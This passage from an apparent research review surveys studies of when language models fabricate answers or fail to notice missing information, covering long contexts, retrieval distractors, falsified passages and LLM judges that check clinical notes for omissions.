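Fabrication doesn't always rise with context length. In Roig's larger study, seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The fabrication rate fell from 47.4% to 28.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 43.1% to 34.4% for Granite 4.0 H Small, and from 40.0% to 32.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Roig points out that all three are poor models that got worse overall. The rate for GLM 4.7, a better model, fell from 16.3% to 10.4% before rising to 46.7% at 200,000 tokens. The other three models improved by about 1 to 3 points.

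Lewis's figures show the same pattern more widely. Twenty-seven of 72 models, including strong ones such as GPT-5.4, fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but all 27 lost grounding accuracy. For example, the fabrication rate of Gemma 4 31B without reasoning fell from 7.5% to 4.4%, while its grounding accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.8%.

A model would produce this pattern if it had only become more likely to answer "Unknown", whether or not the documents contained the answer. Its criterion would shift, but its ability to distinguish the two cases (d′) would stay the same.

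The published scores can't confirm this, because they count both wrong values and false "Unknown" answers as grounding errors. At 200,000 tokens, GLM-4.6 correctly reported a gap on 30.5% of the unanswerable questions and got 47.0% of the answerable ones wrong. If most of those errors were false reports of a gap, the model could no longer tell the two kinds of question apart. If most were wrong values, it could still tell them apart to some extent but had become far too ready to answer. A prompt might help with the second problem, but the first calls for a different model or a shorter context.

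Roig planned to publish the models' raw responses, so anyone could count the two kinds of error. The L03 questions ask about optional clauses, and for some of them the correct answer is that the clause isn't there. The count would have to exclude those questions, which also means the grounding score already includes a little absence detection.

### Telling a model not to make things up

A company worried about fabrication would probably first add an instruction against it to the prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such an instruction in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They summarised Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* to the lengths they needed and inserted invented facts about its characters. Four models then answered quizzes of 30 questions. Each question tested whether the model could retrieve an inserted fact (literal extraction), draw an inference from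 the facts, or recognise that the story didn't contain the information (faithfulness).

The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer that followed from the text. The second prompt also told it to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither stated nor implied, and not to make assumptions. It ended with "Don't make it up." These are averages over ten context lengths, up to each model's maximum, and ten positions of the facts.

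| Model | Faithfulness, standard → warning | Literal extraction, standard → warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% |

The warning prevented more than half of ChatGPT-5-mini's fabrications and about a third of DeepSeek's, but did almost nothing for the other two models. It also made ChatGPT-5-mini start to miss facts that were in the story, though it had very little of this effect on DeepSeek.

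The warning led to many more lost correct answers in long contexts. At ChatGPT-5-mini's maximum of 272,000 tokens, it raised faithfulness from 73% to 90% but lowered literal extraction from 89% to 72% and correct inferences from 88% to 68%. For every fabrication it prevented, the model lost about one correct answer of each kind. If all the errors on literal questions were false reports that the fact was missing, d′ was 1.84 without the warning and 1.86 with it, so the model had become more cautious but no better at recognising a gap. The same happened with Claude Opus 4.7 when Liu and colleagues gave it a strict warning.

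That calculation is less certain for the standard prompt, which gave the model no explicit way to decline. The second prompt both offered a way to decline and forbade assumptions, so a third prompt that only offered "Not mentioned" might have kept more of the correct answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that softer wording would suppress fewer correct answers but allow more fabrications, though they didn't test it.

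In a separate experiment they scattered ten facts through the full context in various patterns. When the facts followed a bell curve, with most near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini found 60% of them with the standard prompt and none with the warning, while its faithfulness rose from 80% to 100%. Each score comes from one quiz with ten questions of each kind, so the exact percentages mean little. But with the warning, the model was evidently not checking whether each fact was there, since it found none of them and still scored 100% for faithfulness.

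The two models in this study that did worse at long lengths lost more of their ability to find facts than to notice missing ones, like most of the models in Lewis's report. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini's literal extraction at its maximum length was 7.4 points below its average over all lengths, while its faithfulness was only 1.1 points below. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were 10.7 and 5.2 points. Gemini and DeepSeek lost hardly any literal extraction.

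### More text, or more similar text?

RIKER makes a context longer by adding documents from the same templates. In Roig's first study, the shortest collection had 110 documents, including 10 leases, and the longest had 637, including 60 leases. For a question about one lease's missing termination fee, each additional lease that does specify a fee is a hard negative. Longer collections therefore contain more hard negatives, and the effect of these can't be separated from the effect of length in the results.

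Both the added length and the additional leases could matter, since Du and colleagues found that models lose accuracy even when the added text is blank. A test could separate the two effects by keeping the same ten leases and filling the rest of the 200,000 tokens with unrelated documents. If GLM-4.6 still fabricated most of the time, the additional leases could not be the main cause. RIKER's hard negatives were also not chosen deliberately, and a system that selects passages for their similarity to the question would supply a higher concentration of them.

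The question format may also affect the results. RIKER's questions come with instructions such as "Reply with only the number", and a model that takes such an instruction literally cannot report that there is no number. Real documents are also messier, with scanning errors and contradictions that the templates leave out.

Roig works for Kamiwaza, which sells AI to businesses, and the research firm Signal65 provided computing power for both studies. Lewis works for Signal65 and wrote the follow-up in partnership with Kamiwaza. Both companies promote RIKER to businesses choosing a model, though neither makes any of the models compared. Marking answers against a database leaves less room for bias than using a human or AI judge, but an independent replication would still be useful.

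Roig's larger study has no closed models, and Lewis added only a few from OpenAI. Dilmegani tested more closed models in *HALC-Bench*, using transcripts of company earnings calls. The test has 204 claims about figures that the company never mentioned, such as DocuSign's carbon emissions for a particular quarter. Transcripts from other companies, which often discuss similar figures, fill the rest of the context. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "not mentioned" 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% and GPT-5.4-mini 33.3%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it used Claude Code's tools to search the transcripts as a file, while the other models had the text in their context.

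These contexts ranged from 150,000 to a million tokens, but Dilmegani tested each model at only one length, so we can't tell from the scores whether length was the problem. The marking is also strict. A model that answers "no" to the claim about DocuSign's emissions gets no credit, even though "no" could just mean that the transcript doesn't support the claim. All 204 claims are about missing figures, so a model that answered "not mentioned" every time would get a perfect score.

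## Retrieved passages that resemble an answer but do not contain it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds the passages in a collection that best match a question and adds them to the model's context. The model answers from those passages, so it can use documents that were not in its training data.

A search system of this kind returns its best matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question. The model then gets a short context made up almost entirely of hard negatives, passages that resemble an answer but do not contain it. RIKER's 200,000-token contexts contained such passages only incidentally.

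### What counts as enough

To study this situation, researchers first need a rule for deciding whether a set of passages contains enough information to answer a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if there is an answer that would be plausible for the question, given what the context contains. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

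Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage stating that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also includes the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because no train runs from Texas to France.

A working system can use this definition on live questions because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The context doesn't have to be true either, so a passage that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient. This matters for the experiments with falsified passages below.

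Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, marking whether each context contained enough information to answer the question. They made the set difficult, for example by including insufficient passages that mention the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93.0% of the labels. Searching the context for the words of the correct answer matched 80.9%, but this only works if the correct answer is already known. With an error rate of 7%, some of the contexts that Gemini labels insufficient will contain enough information.

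### How models of 2024 responded

The researchers then applied the rater to three standard tests. FreshQA has questions about recent facts, while HotpotQA and Musique have questions that often require combining facts from several passages. The rater classified the passages as sufficient context for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the Musique questions.

Models abstained less when given retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is the intended effect of RAG, since many of the passages contain the answer. The exact sizes of the drops are also doubtful, because the study's other figures show Claude answering about half or more of the questions correctly on every test, which is hard to reconcile with a 52% abstention rate.

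The 115 hand-labelled items give a clearer picture, because they separate the two kinds of context.

| Model | Abstained, sufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong answer, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

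All five models could tell sufficient from insufficient context fairly well, but they still gave wrong answers to 15–40% of the questions they should have declined. Only 52 items had insufficient context, so each one accounts for about 2 percentage points.

The models also gave many right answers that the passages did not support. On the standard tests, the leading models were correct on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. They knew some of the answers from training. They could guess others, such as whether the United States would see a total eclipse that year, or which of two bands has more members. Sometimes a passage supplied part of the information and the model knew the rest. For example, the passages for a question about an actress's role in a sitcom name the actress but not the role.

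This complicates any test that uses public facts to measure whether a model notices missing information, because a reader can't tell a fabricated answer from a remembered one without checking it.

### Deciding when to answer

Joren and colleagues combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, a procedure they call selective generation. Abstaining whenever the rater finds the context insufficient would discard all the correct answers that models give in those cases.

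The model first gives its answer and an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. For open models, where repeated queries cost little, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was right. A smaller rater called FLAMe then splits the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens and rates whether each contains enough information to answer the question. If any chunk is sufficient, the whole context counts as sufficient. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the confidence estimate and the rater's verdict into one score that predicts whether the answer is wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error passes a threshold chosen by the operator.

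Moving the threshold trades coverage, the share of questions the system answers, against accuracy on those questions. A hospital might accept low coverage to get high accuracy, while someone brainstorming might tolerate more errors to get more answers.

Adding the rater's verdict raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The gain depended heavily on the model and the test. For Gemma, it exceeded 10% on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, but on Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right, the regression gave the verdict no weight. Chunking may also lead the rater to judge sufficient context insufficient on tests like Musique, because half of the answer may be in one chunk and half in another.

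Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain when context was insufficient, but it abstained less often afterward. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 Musique examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples with insufficient context. The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning with unchanged answers reduced abstention to zero, so the 400 examples had some effect, but far too little to restore the original rate.

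### Random passages and similar ones

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of irrelevant passage, which Joren and colleagues did not do, and kept the number of passages fixed. They used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and 4,876 passages from the handbook that judges there use to direct juries. One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The relevant passage states that the court may excuse such a juror, so the correct answer is no.

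Each question had an answerable version, with the relevant passage and nine distractors in the context, and an unanswerable version, with ten distractors. The researchers never drew distractors from the same part of the handbook as the relevant passage, to avoid including the answer by accident.

They chose the distractors in five ways: at random, and with BM25, Contriever, Nomic and GloVe. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Contriever and Nomic are neural models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GloVe is an older technique that does the same for individual words.

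Four open-weight models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered every question using the supplied passages, so each cell of the table covers 400 responses. An ideal answer is correct, complete and fully supported by the passages.

| Distractors | Ideal answers, relevant passage present | Correct refusals, relevant passage absent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.0% | 95.0% |
| GloVe | 54.5% | 90.0% |
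| Contriever | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| BM25 | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Nomic | 57.5% | 73.8% |

With random distractors, the models answered only one unanswerable question in twenty. With distractors from BM25 or Nomic, they answered about one in four.

The experiment has the four-cell design described in the first section, but it compares similar distractors with random ones instead of many with few. Switching from random to BM25 distractors lowered scores by 2.2 points when the relevant passage was present and by 21.0 points when it was absent, a difference of 18.8 points. The difference was 14.7 points for Nomic and 11.7 for Contriever. Similar distractors therefore harmed the models' ability to notice missing information much more than their ability to answer.

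A greater overall tendency to answer can't explain this. The models attempted slightly fewer of the answerable questions with BM25 distractors (75.0%) than with random ones (78.5%), even though they attempted far more of the unanswerable questions. If every question they did not attempt was a refusal, d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. This is some of the best evidence so far that distractors can damage models' ability to detect missing information.

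GloVe doesn't fit the pattern, because its distractors did little harm when the relevant passage was absent but the most harm when it was present. Franzone and colleagues describe these distractors as off-topic when explaining the refusals and as semantically similar when explaining the answers, so at least one explanation is incomplete. In the answerable column, the gap between GloVe and the two neural methods is small enough to be chance, but the gap between GloVe and random distractors probably isn't.

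Some of the questions labeled unanswerable may also have been answerable. The handbook may cover the same rule in more than one part, and a good search method is more likely than random selection to find the other part. Franzone and colleagues counted any attempt to answer an unanswerable question as a failure, without checking whether the passages supported it. Some of the 26% of BM25 cases in which the models did not refuse could therefore be correct answers based on evidence left in the passages. A lawyer could settle this by reading those responses.

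### The same contrast in older models

An earlier experiment suggests the same. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) tested six older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on SQuAD 2.0 and three sets of science questions. They removed each question's passage, replaced it with one from another question chosen at random, or kept it and added a random passage.

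Replacing the right passage with a random, obviously irrelevant one made most models abstain far more often. On the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, GPT-3.5 abstained 3.7% of the time with the right passage, 40.8% with no passage and 99.2% with a random one. Perhaps the model is more likely to answer from memory when it has no passage, but tries to answer from the passage when it has one, even if it is irrelevant.

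The results for SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions bear more directly on similarity, because Wen and colleagues in effect kept each question and replaced its paragraph, a hard negative, with a random passage.

| Abstention on unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions | Paragraph on the same topic | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 | 82.0% | 99.2% |
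| Vicuna | 64.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9% | 84.2% |

All six models abstained more often with the random passage, by 15 to 59 points. Newer models would presumably do better in the left-hand column, but the legal study found a difference in the same direction using different models, questions and ways of choosing the similar text.

Random passages did not always make models abstain more often. On questions about computer science papers, four of the six models abstained somewhat less often with a random passage than with none. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, no model abstained with a random passage, and GPT-3.5 tended to answer "no". The prompt partly explains this, since it included an instruction to answer such questions only "Yes" or "No" but also offered "Unanswerable" as an option. When Wen and colleagues removed the yes-or-no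 instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 abstained much more on these questions.

### Missing evidence and falsified evidence

Passages that resemble an answer do not always cause fabrication. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) found that even small models can do very well with them. The study tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each context had five passages.

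In the "missing" condition, all five passages are hard negatives, the passages that a search system ranked highest among those containing no form of the answer. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context lacked the necessary information, they answered at most 1% of these questions. Without that instruction, they answered at most 3.6%, except for Phi, which answered 26.7% on Natural Questions.

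In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan took a passage with the right answer, replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, and added four hard negatives. For example, when the question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the original passage names Tami Lynn and the falsified version names Anne Archer. With the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average. The rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. In 63% of those answers, the models repeated the wrong answer from the falsified passage.

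The 41.6% does not measure how well the model detects missing information. The passage about Anne Archer is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because it supports a definite and plausible answer. The model was told to check whether the context contained enough information, and the context did. To notice the problem, the model would have to know from elsewhere that the passage is false. The user gets a wrong answer whether evidence is missing or false, but a better instruction to abstain can help when it is missing, while false evidence calls for another source.

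Setiawan compared five ways of deciding when to abstain. The false abstentions in the table are for questions that the model could answer correctly from good passages. They were measured with three passages that contained the evidence and two hard negatives.

| Method | Answered despite falsified passage | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 8.7% |
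| Same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 55.7% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 51.4% |

Reasoning about whether the context was sufficient hardly helped, as one would expect when the context is sufficient but false. The last two methods run the same question through the model without any passages and look for a conflict. They detected many more falsified passages but rejected about half of the questions the model could have answered. They are also least useful for facts the model doesn't know, which is where RAG is most useful.

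### Why the hard negatives did so little harm

Setiawan's models answered almost none of the questions when given five hard negatives, while the much larger models tested by Franzone and colleagues answered about a quarter when given ten. The number of passages is unlikely to explain the difference, because the larger models answered only 5% when given ten random passages.

The questions differ more. Most of Setiawan's ask for a name, date or place, while a legal question usually asks whether some rule applies. A passage on the same topic as one of Setiawan's questions may contain nothing of the right type to be an answer. A passage about a neighbouring legal rule can look like part of an argument for "yes" or "no", and a model can build an answer from it. The plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs may work in the same way.

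The format may also matter, because Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain" before writing anything else. They were also generally cautious, leaving 21% of the questions unanswered even when all five passages contained the evidence. Setiawan also removed any passage containing the answer's wording, which guards more strictly against leftover evidence than avoiding one part of a handbook.

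If the type of question is the main reason, the most harmful distractors would be passages that offer something the model can use as an answer, rather than any passage on a similar topic. In the payment job, the old provider's timeout is such a passage. A file describing the new provider's refund policy also resembles the question, but it contains nothing the agent could copy as an answer. An experimenter could test this by comparing hard negatives with and without a candidate answer of the right type, at equal similarity to the question.

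### Filtering passages before the model sees them

Since models are poor at rejecting misleading passages, another program could screen for them first. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) trained a small classifier, the Sieve, to reject sets of documents that contradict one another. Only sets that pass go to a language model, the Sage, which has learned either to answer or to report that the evidence is missing. The Sage has about 54 times as many parameters as the Sieve, so rejecting a set before it reaches the Sage also saves computing time.

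On a test built from Google results, the untrained language model handled 10.2% of cases correctly. Training the Sage alone raised this to 66.4%, adding the Sieve alone raised it to 76.9%, and doing both raised it to 79.6%. Abstaining earns full credit in the 126 of 226 cases whose documents contain misleading material. Another 49 cases have no evidence, so if any kind of abstention counts, a program that always abstained would have scored 77.4%. Won and colleagues also report a score for telling the three situations apart, which rose from 0.18 to 0.73 out of 1. This is better evidence that the system does more than refuse.

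The Sieve's "distracted" cases always include a document with the true answer alongside the misleading one. The Sieve therefore detects contradictions between documents, and a set of hard negatives with no true answer to contradict should pass through. On medical questions, over 90% of the sets without evidence did pass, which leaves the language model to detect that the answer is missing.

Separating the two problems is still useful because it shows what to do after abstaining. When the Sieve rejected a set, Won and colleagues removed each of the five documents in turn, checked the rest again and gave the cleaned set to the Sage. On 113 rejected sets from the Google test, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7%. This works only if the set contains the true answer. Otherwise, the sensible next step is another search, which the researchers propose but did not measure.

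### How few similar passages it takes

Filtering out most of the near misses may help little if a handful are enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* provides the most detailed measurements of this effect for long contexts. The researchers placed one passage with the answer in up to 128,000 tokens of other text, then varied how much of that text consisted of hard distractors. They took these from Wikipedia by keyword search and removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the text was either repetitive filler or random Wikipedia passages.

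For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with filler, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. If every hard distractor did equal harm, they would have caused 10%. Results varied between models and tests, but in most of them accuracy dropped steeply at first and then stayed nearly flat as more hard distractors were added.

The explanation follows from how attention divides its weight. If hard distractors make up a share p of the distracting text, the weight on the passage with the answer is

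α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a is the total pull of the distracting text if it were all filler, b is its pull if it were all hard distractors, and c is the pull of the question and instructions, all relative to the passage with the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured the parts of the network that do most of the looking up, and found that a token in a hard distractor attracted about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler. At that ratio, hard distractors that make up 10% of the distracting text account for 0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9), or 97%, of its pull. Adding more has little left to change.

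Every trial included the passage with the answer, so the study did not test unanswerable questions. Its formula suggests that without that passage, a few passages that resemble an answer might still draw most of the attention that goes to the documents, even among many filler passages. Attention weights can't show whether the model would then reject them.

The study also shows that context length itself affects accuracy. When a context contains many hard distractors, shortening it helps more than slightly reducing their share. In one experiment, the researchers cut a context from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either mainly hard distractors or mainly random passages, and accuracy improved about equally. Removing the hard distractors gave an extra benefit only below 47,000 tokens, as their share approached zero.

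### Wrong options in medical questions

The number of near misses also matters in multiple-choice tests, where an experimenter can add them one at a time. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models questions from three medical tests, with one, two or three wrong options per question. One version also included the correct option. The other replaced it with "None of the Above", which the model was supposed to choose after ruling out the rest.

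Every model did worse when the correct option was missing. On difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%, and otherwise they picked a wrong diagnosis. On average, each additional wrong option reduced how often models correctly chose "None of the Above" by nearly twice as much as it reduced their accuracy when the correct option was present. For GPT-5.2, the reduction was three to four times as large. Chance alone can't explain the difference, because both versions of the question have the same number of options.

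The wording of the abstention option also mattered. GPT-5.2's abstention rate on these cases fell to 25% when "I don't know" replaced "None of the Above", and to 20% with "I need assistance". The wrong options stayed the same, so a model can fail to abstain because it is less likely to choose certain wording, because it fails to detect that the answer is missing, or both. The results can't separate these causes, because the questions that included the correct option offered no way to abstain, which made false alarms impossible.

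Another limitation of CLEAR is that the correct diagnosis was missing only from the answer options. The description of the patient stayed complete, so a good doctor could still have worked out the diagnosis. The models had to reject a few proposed answers, whereas a model reading retrieved passages must first work out whether they propose an answer at all. CLEAR is therefore evidence only about the last step, rejecting all the candidates.

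### Similarity and volume

In the legal study, replacing ten random passages with ten that resembled the question lowered correct refusals by up to 21 points. In Lewis's RIKER report, lengthening the context from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens lowered absence detection by about 7 points on average across models, even though the added text included near misses. These figures don't establish which factor is stronger, because they come from different models and tasks and the RIKER average includes a few very large drops. But they make it plausible that similarity to the question matters more than the amount of text when a fact is missing.

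Comparing the effects of text volume and hard distractors directly would require varying both on unanswerable questions. The simplest way would be to repeat *The First Drop of Ink* without the passage that contains the answer, at several lengths, with hard distractors making up 0%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the text. If a few hard distractors caused as many fabricated answers in a short context as in a long one, volume would matter little.

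If similarity does matter more, better search will also make missing answers harder for the model to notice. A company that replaces a crude search engine with one that matches by meaning will find more answers when they exist, but when they don't, the new engine will return passages that look more like answers. A test that uses only answerable questions will show only the improvement. Agents that choose their own searches can make the problem worse by searching until something seems close enough.

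## Checking clinical notes for facts that were left out

In the retrieval experiments, the question specified which fact to look for, but a model that checks a summary against its source has no such question to guide it.

In medicine, this situation arises with AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts a clinical note for the doctor to sign. Companies check these notes in bulk with a second model, the judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges detect omissions.

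The judge can check a wrong drug dose in a note against the dose the doctor mentioned, but if the note leaves out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, there is nothing in the note to check. The judge has to find the remark about the allergy in a conversation that is mostly about other things, without being told to look for allergies. It also can't treat every difference between the conversation and the note as a mistake, as a model could in AbsenceBench, because a good note leaves out most of what people said.

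### How often scribes leave something out

In a companion audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. One model flagged possible errors, two models tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error and 15.4% had an omission. In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note records a prescription and no allergy status. Another note includes the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis.

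These rates depend on how strict the reviewers are. On a sample of the proposed errors, one model confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Two clinicians separately checked small samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. One upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and the other upheld 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples genuine. The true omission rate is therefore probably higher than 15.4%.

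### Making sure that a fact is missing

Clinicians' own notes can't be the standard of completeness in a test of judges. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 such notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and it found at least one important discrepancy in every note.

The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. A model that had not seen any of the notes listed the facts in each transcript on a "fact sheet", with a supporting quotation for each fact. Three more model calls checked the sheet. The team had written its own fact sheets for 27 consultations, and this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts in them. The team then corrected each clinician's note against the fact sheet and used the corrected version as the clean note.

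Deleting a fact from a clean note was hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact 126 times, and 55 attempts (44%) failed their checks. The most common reasons were that the fact still appeared somewhere in the note or that the note read as if someone had cut something from it. Some targets were also poorly defined, such as a patient's whole surgical history, which is several facts.

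The benchmark has 500 pairs, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one error. The team used 495 for evaluation. In 293 of these the copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it contains an added or altered one. Of the 293 omissions, 150 leave no trace of the fact, 86 leave a fragment, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. Two models also graded each omission as critical, supporting or peripheral. Omitting a critical fact, such as a drug allergy, could change treatment or endanger the patient. Omitting a supporting fact, such as that the patient lives alone, makes the record worse but probably wouldn't change what happens next. Omitting a peripheral fact has no plausible consequence.

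Fox and colleagues always gave the judges the whole transcript and never varied how much of it was irrelevant. Their results can show whether judges find omissions harder to detect than commissions in a realistic conversation, but not how much the irrelevant talk adds to the difficulty.

### Eight judges

The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than the clean version, with ties counting as half. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

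Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT model by varying three things. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once or eight times with the results averaged. All eight judges ran without reasoning, to match what companies typically spend on such checks.

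| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Flagged, omission | Flagged, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
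| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79–0.94 for commissions and 0.50–0.63 for omissions. The 0.50 came from a judge that checked only faithfulness, which would be expected to miss omissions. However, the judges that also checked completeness reached only 0.54–0.63 on omissions.

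In practice, a company has no clean version of a note to compare it with, so the relevant measure is how often the judge flags a single note, shown in the last two columns. None of the eight judges flagged notes with omissions much more often than clean ones. The judge that did best on pairs caught 8.3% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean notes.

The commissions might have been unusually easy to spot, like the lines about Harry Potter in AbsenceBench. To check, the researchers gave the same judge 300 clinical texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians labelled the errors. It scored 0.827, lower than its 0.939 on the planted commissions but far above any omission score.

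### Changes that mostly moved the threshold

The table shows how the judge's results change when it is also told to check for missing information. With a yes-or-no answer, the share of omissions it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but the share of clean notes it flagged also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%. On MEDEC, which contains no omissions, the added instruction raised the share flagged from 87.8% to 96.8% for texts with errors and from 52.8% to 72.9% for correct texts.

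Asking the judge for a score instead of a yes or no made it flag fewer notes of both kinds. Averaging eight answers slightly improved paired discrimination but barely changed single-note detection.

One change to the prompt helped the judge catch more omissions. The team's company uses a judge whose instructions include the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting this and a related phrase lowered the share of omissions caught from 16.4% to 13.1%, but then adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The share of clean notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1% throughout. The added instruction therefore improved the judge's ability to distinguish notes with omissions from clean ones, as well as changing its threshold for flagging a note, though it still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

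Fox and colleagues also used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model read descriptions of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. In the main search, one new prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination for the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

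Changing the model helped more than most of these remedies. In a single run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that scores both criteria flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% on the GPT model. A plain judge therefore isn't always useless on single notes, though Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the improvement. Both models were still much worse at detecting omissions than commissions. On Gemini, paired discrimination was 0.683 for omissions and 0.961 for commissions.

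### List the facts, then check each one

The remedy that worked on the GPT model was to replace "Is anything missing?" with many smaller questions. Fox and colleagues did this with a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38.
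3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The second model looks again for any that seem absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

A simpler version without the severity grades had a paired discrimination of 0.786 for omissions on the 47 consultations held back from the prompt searches.

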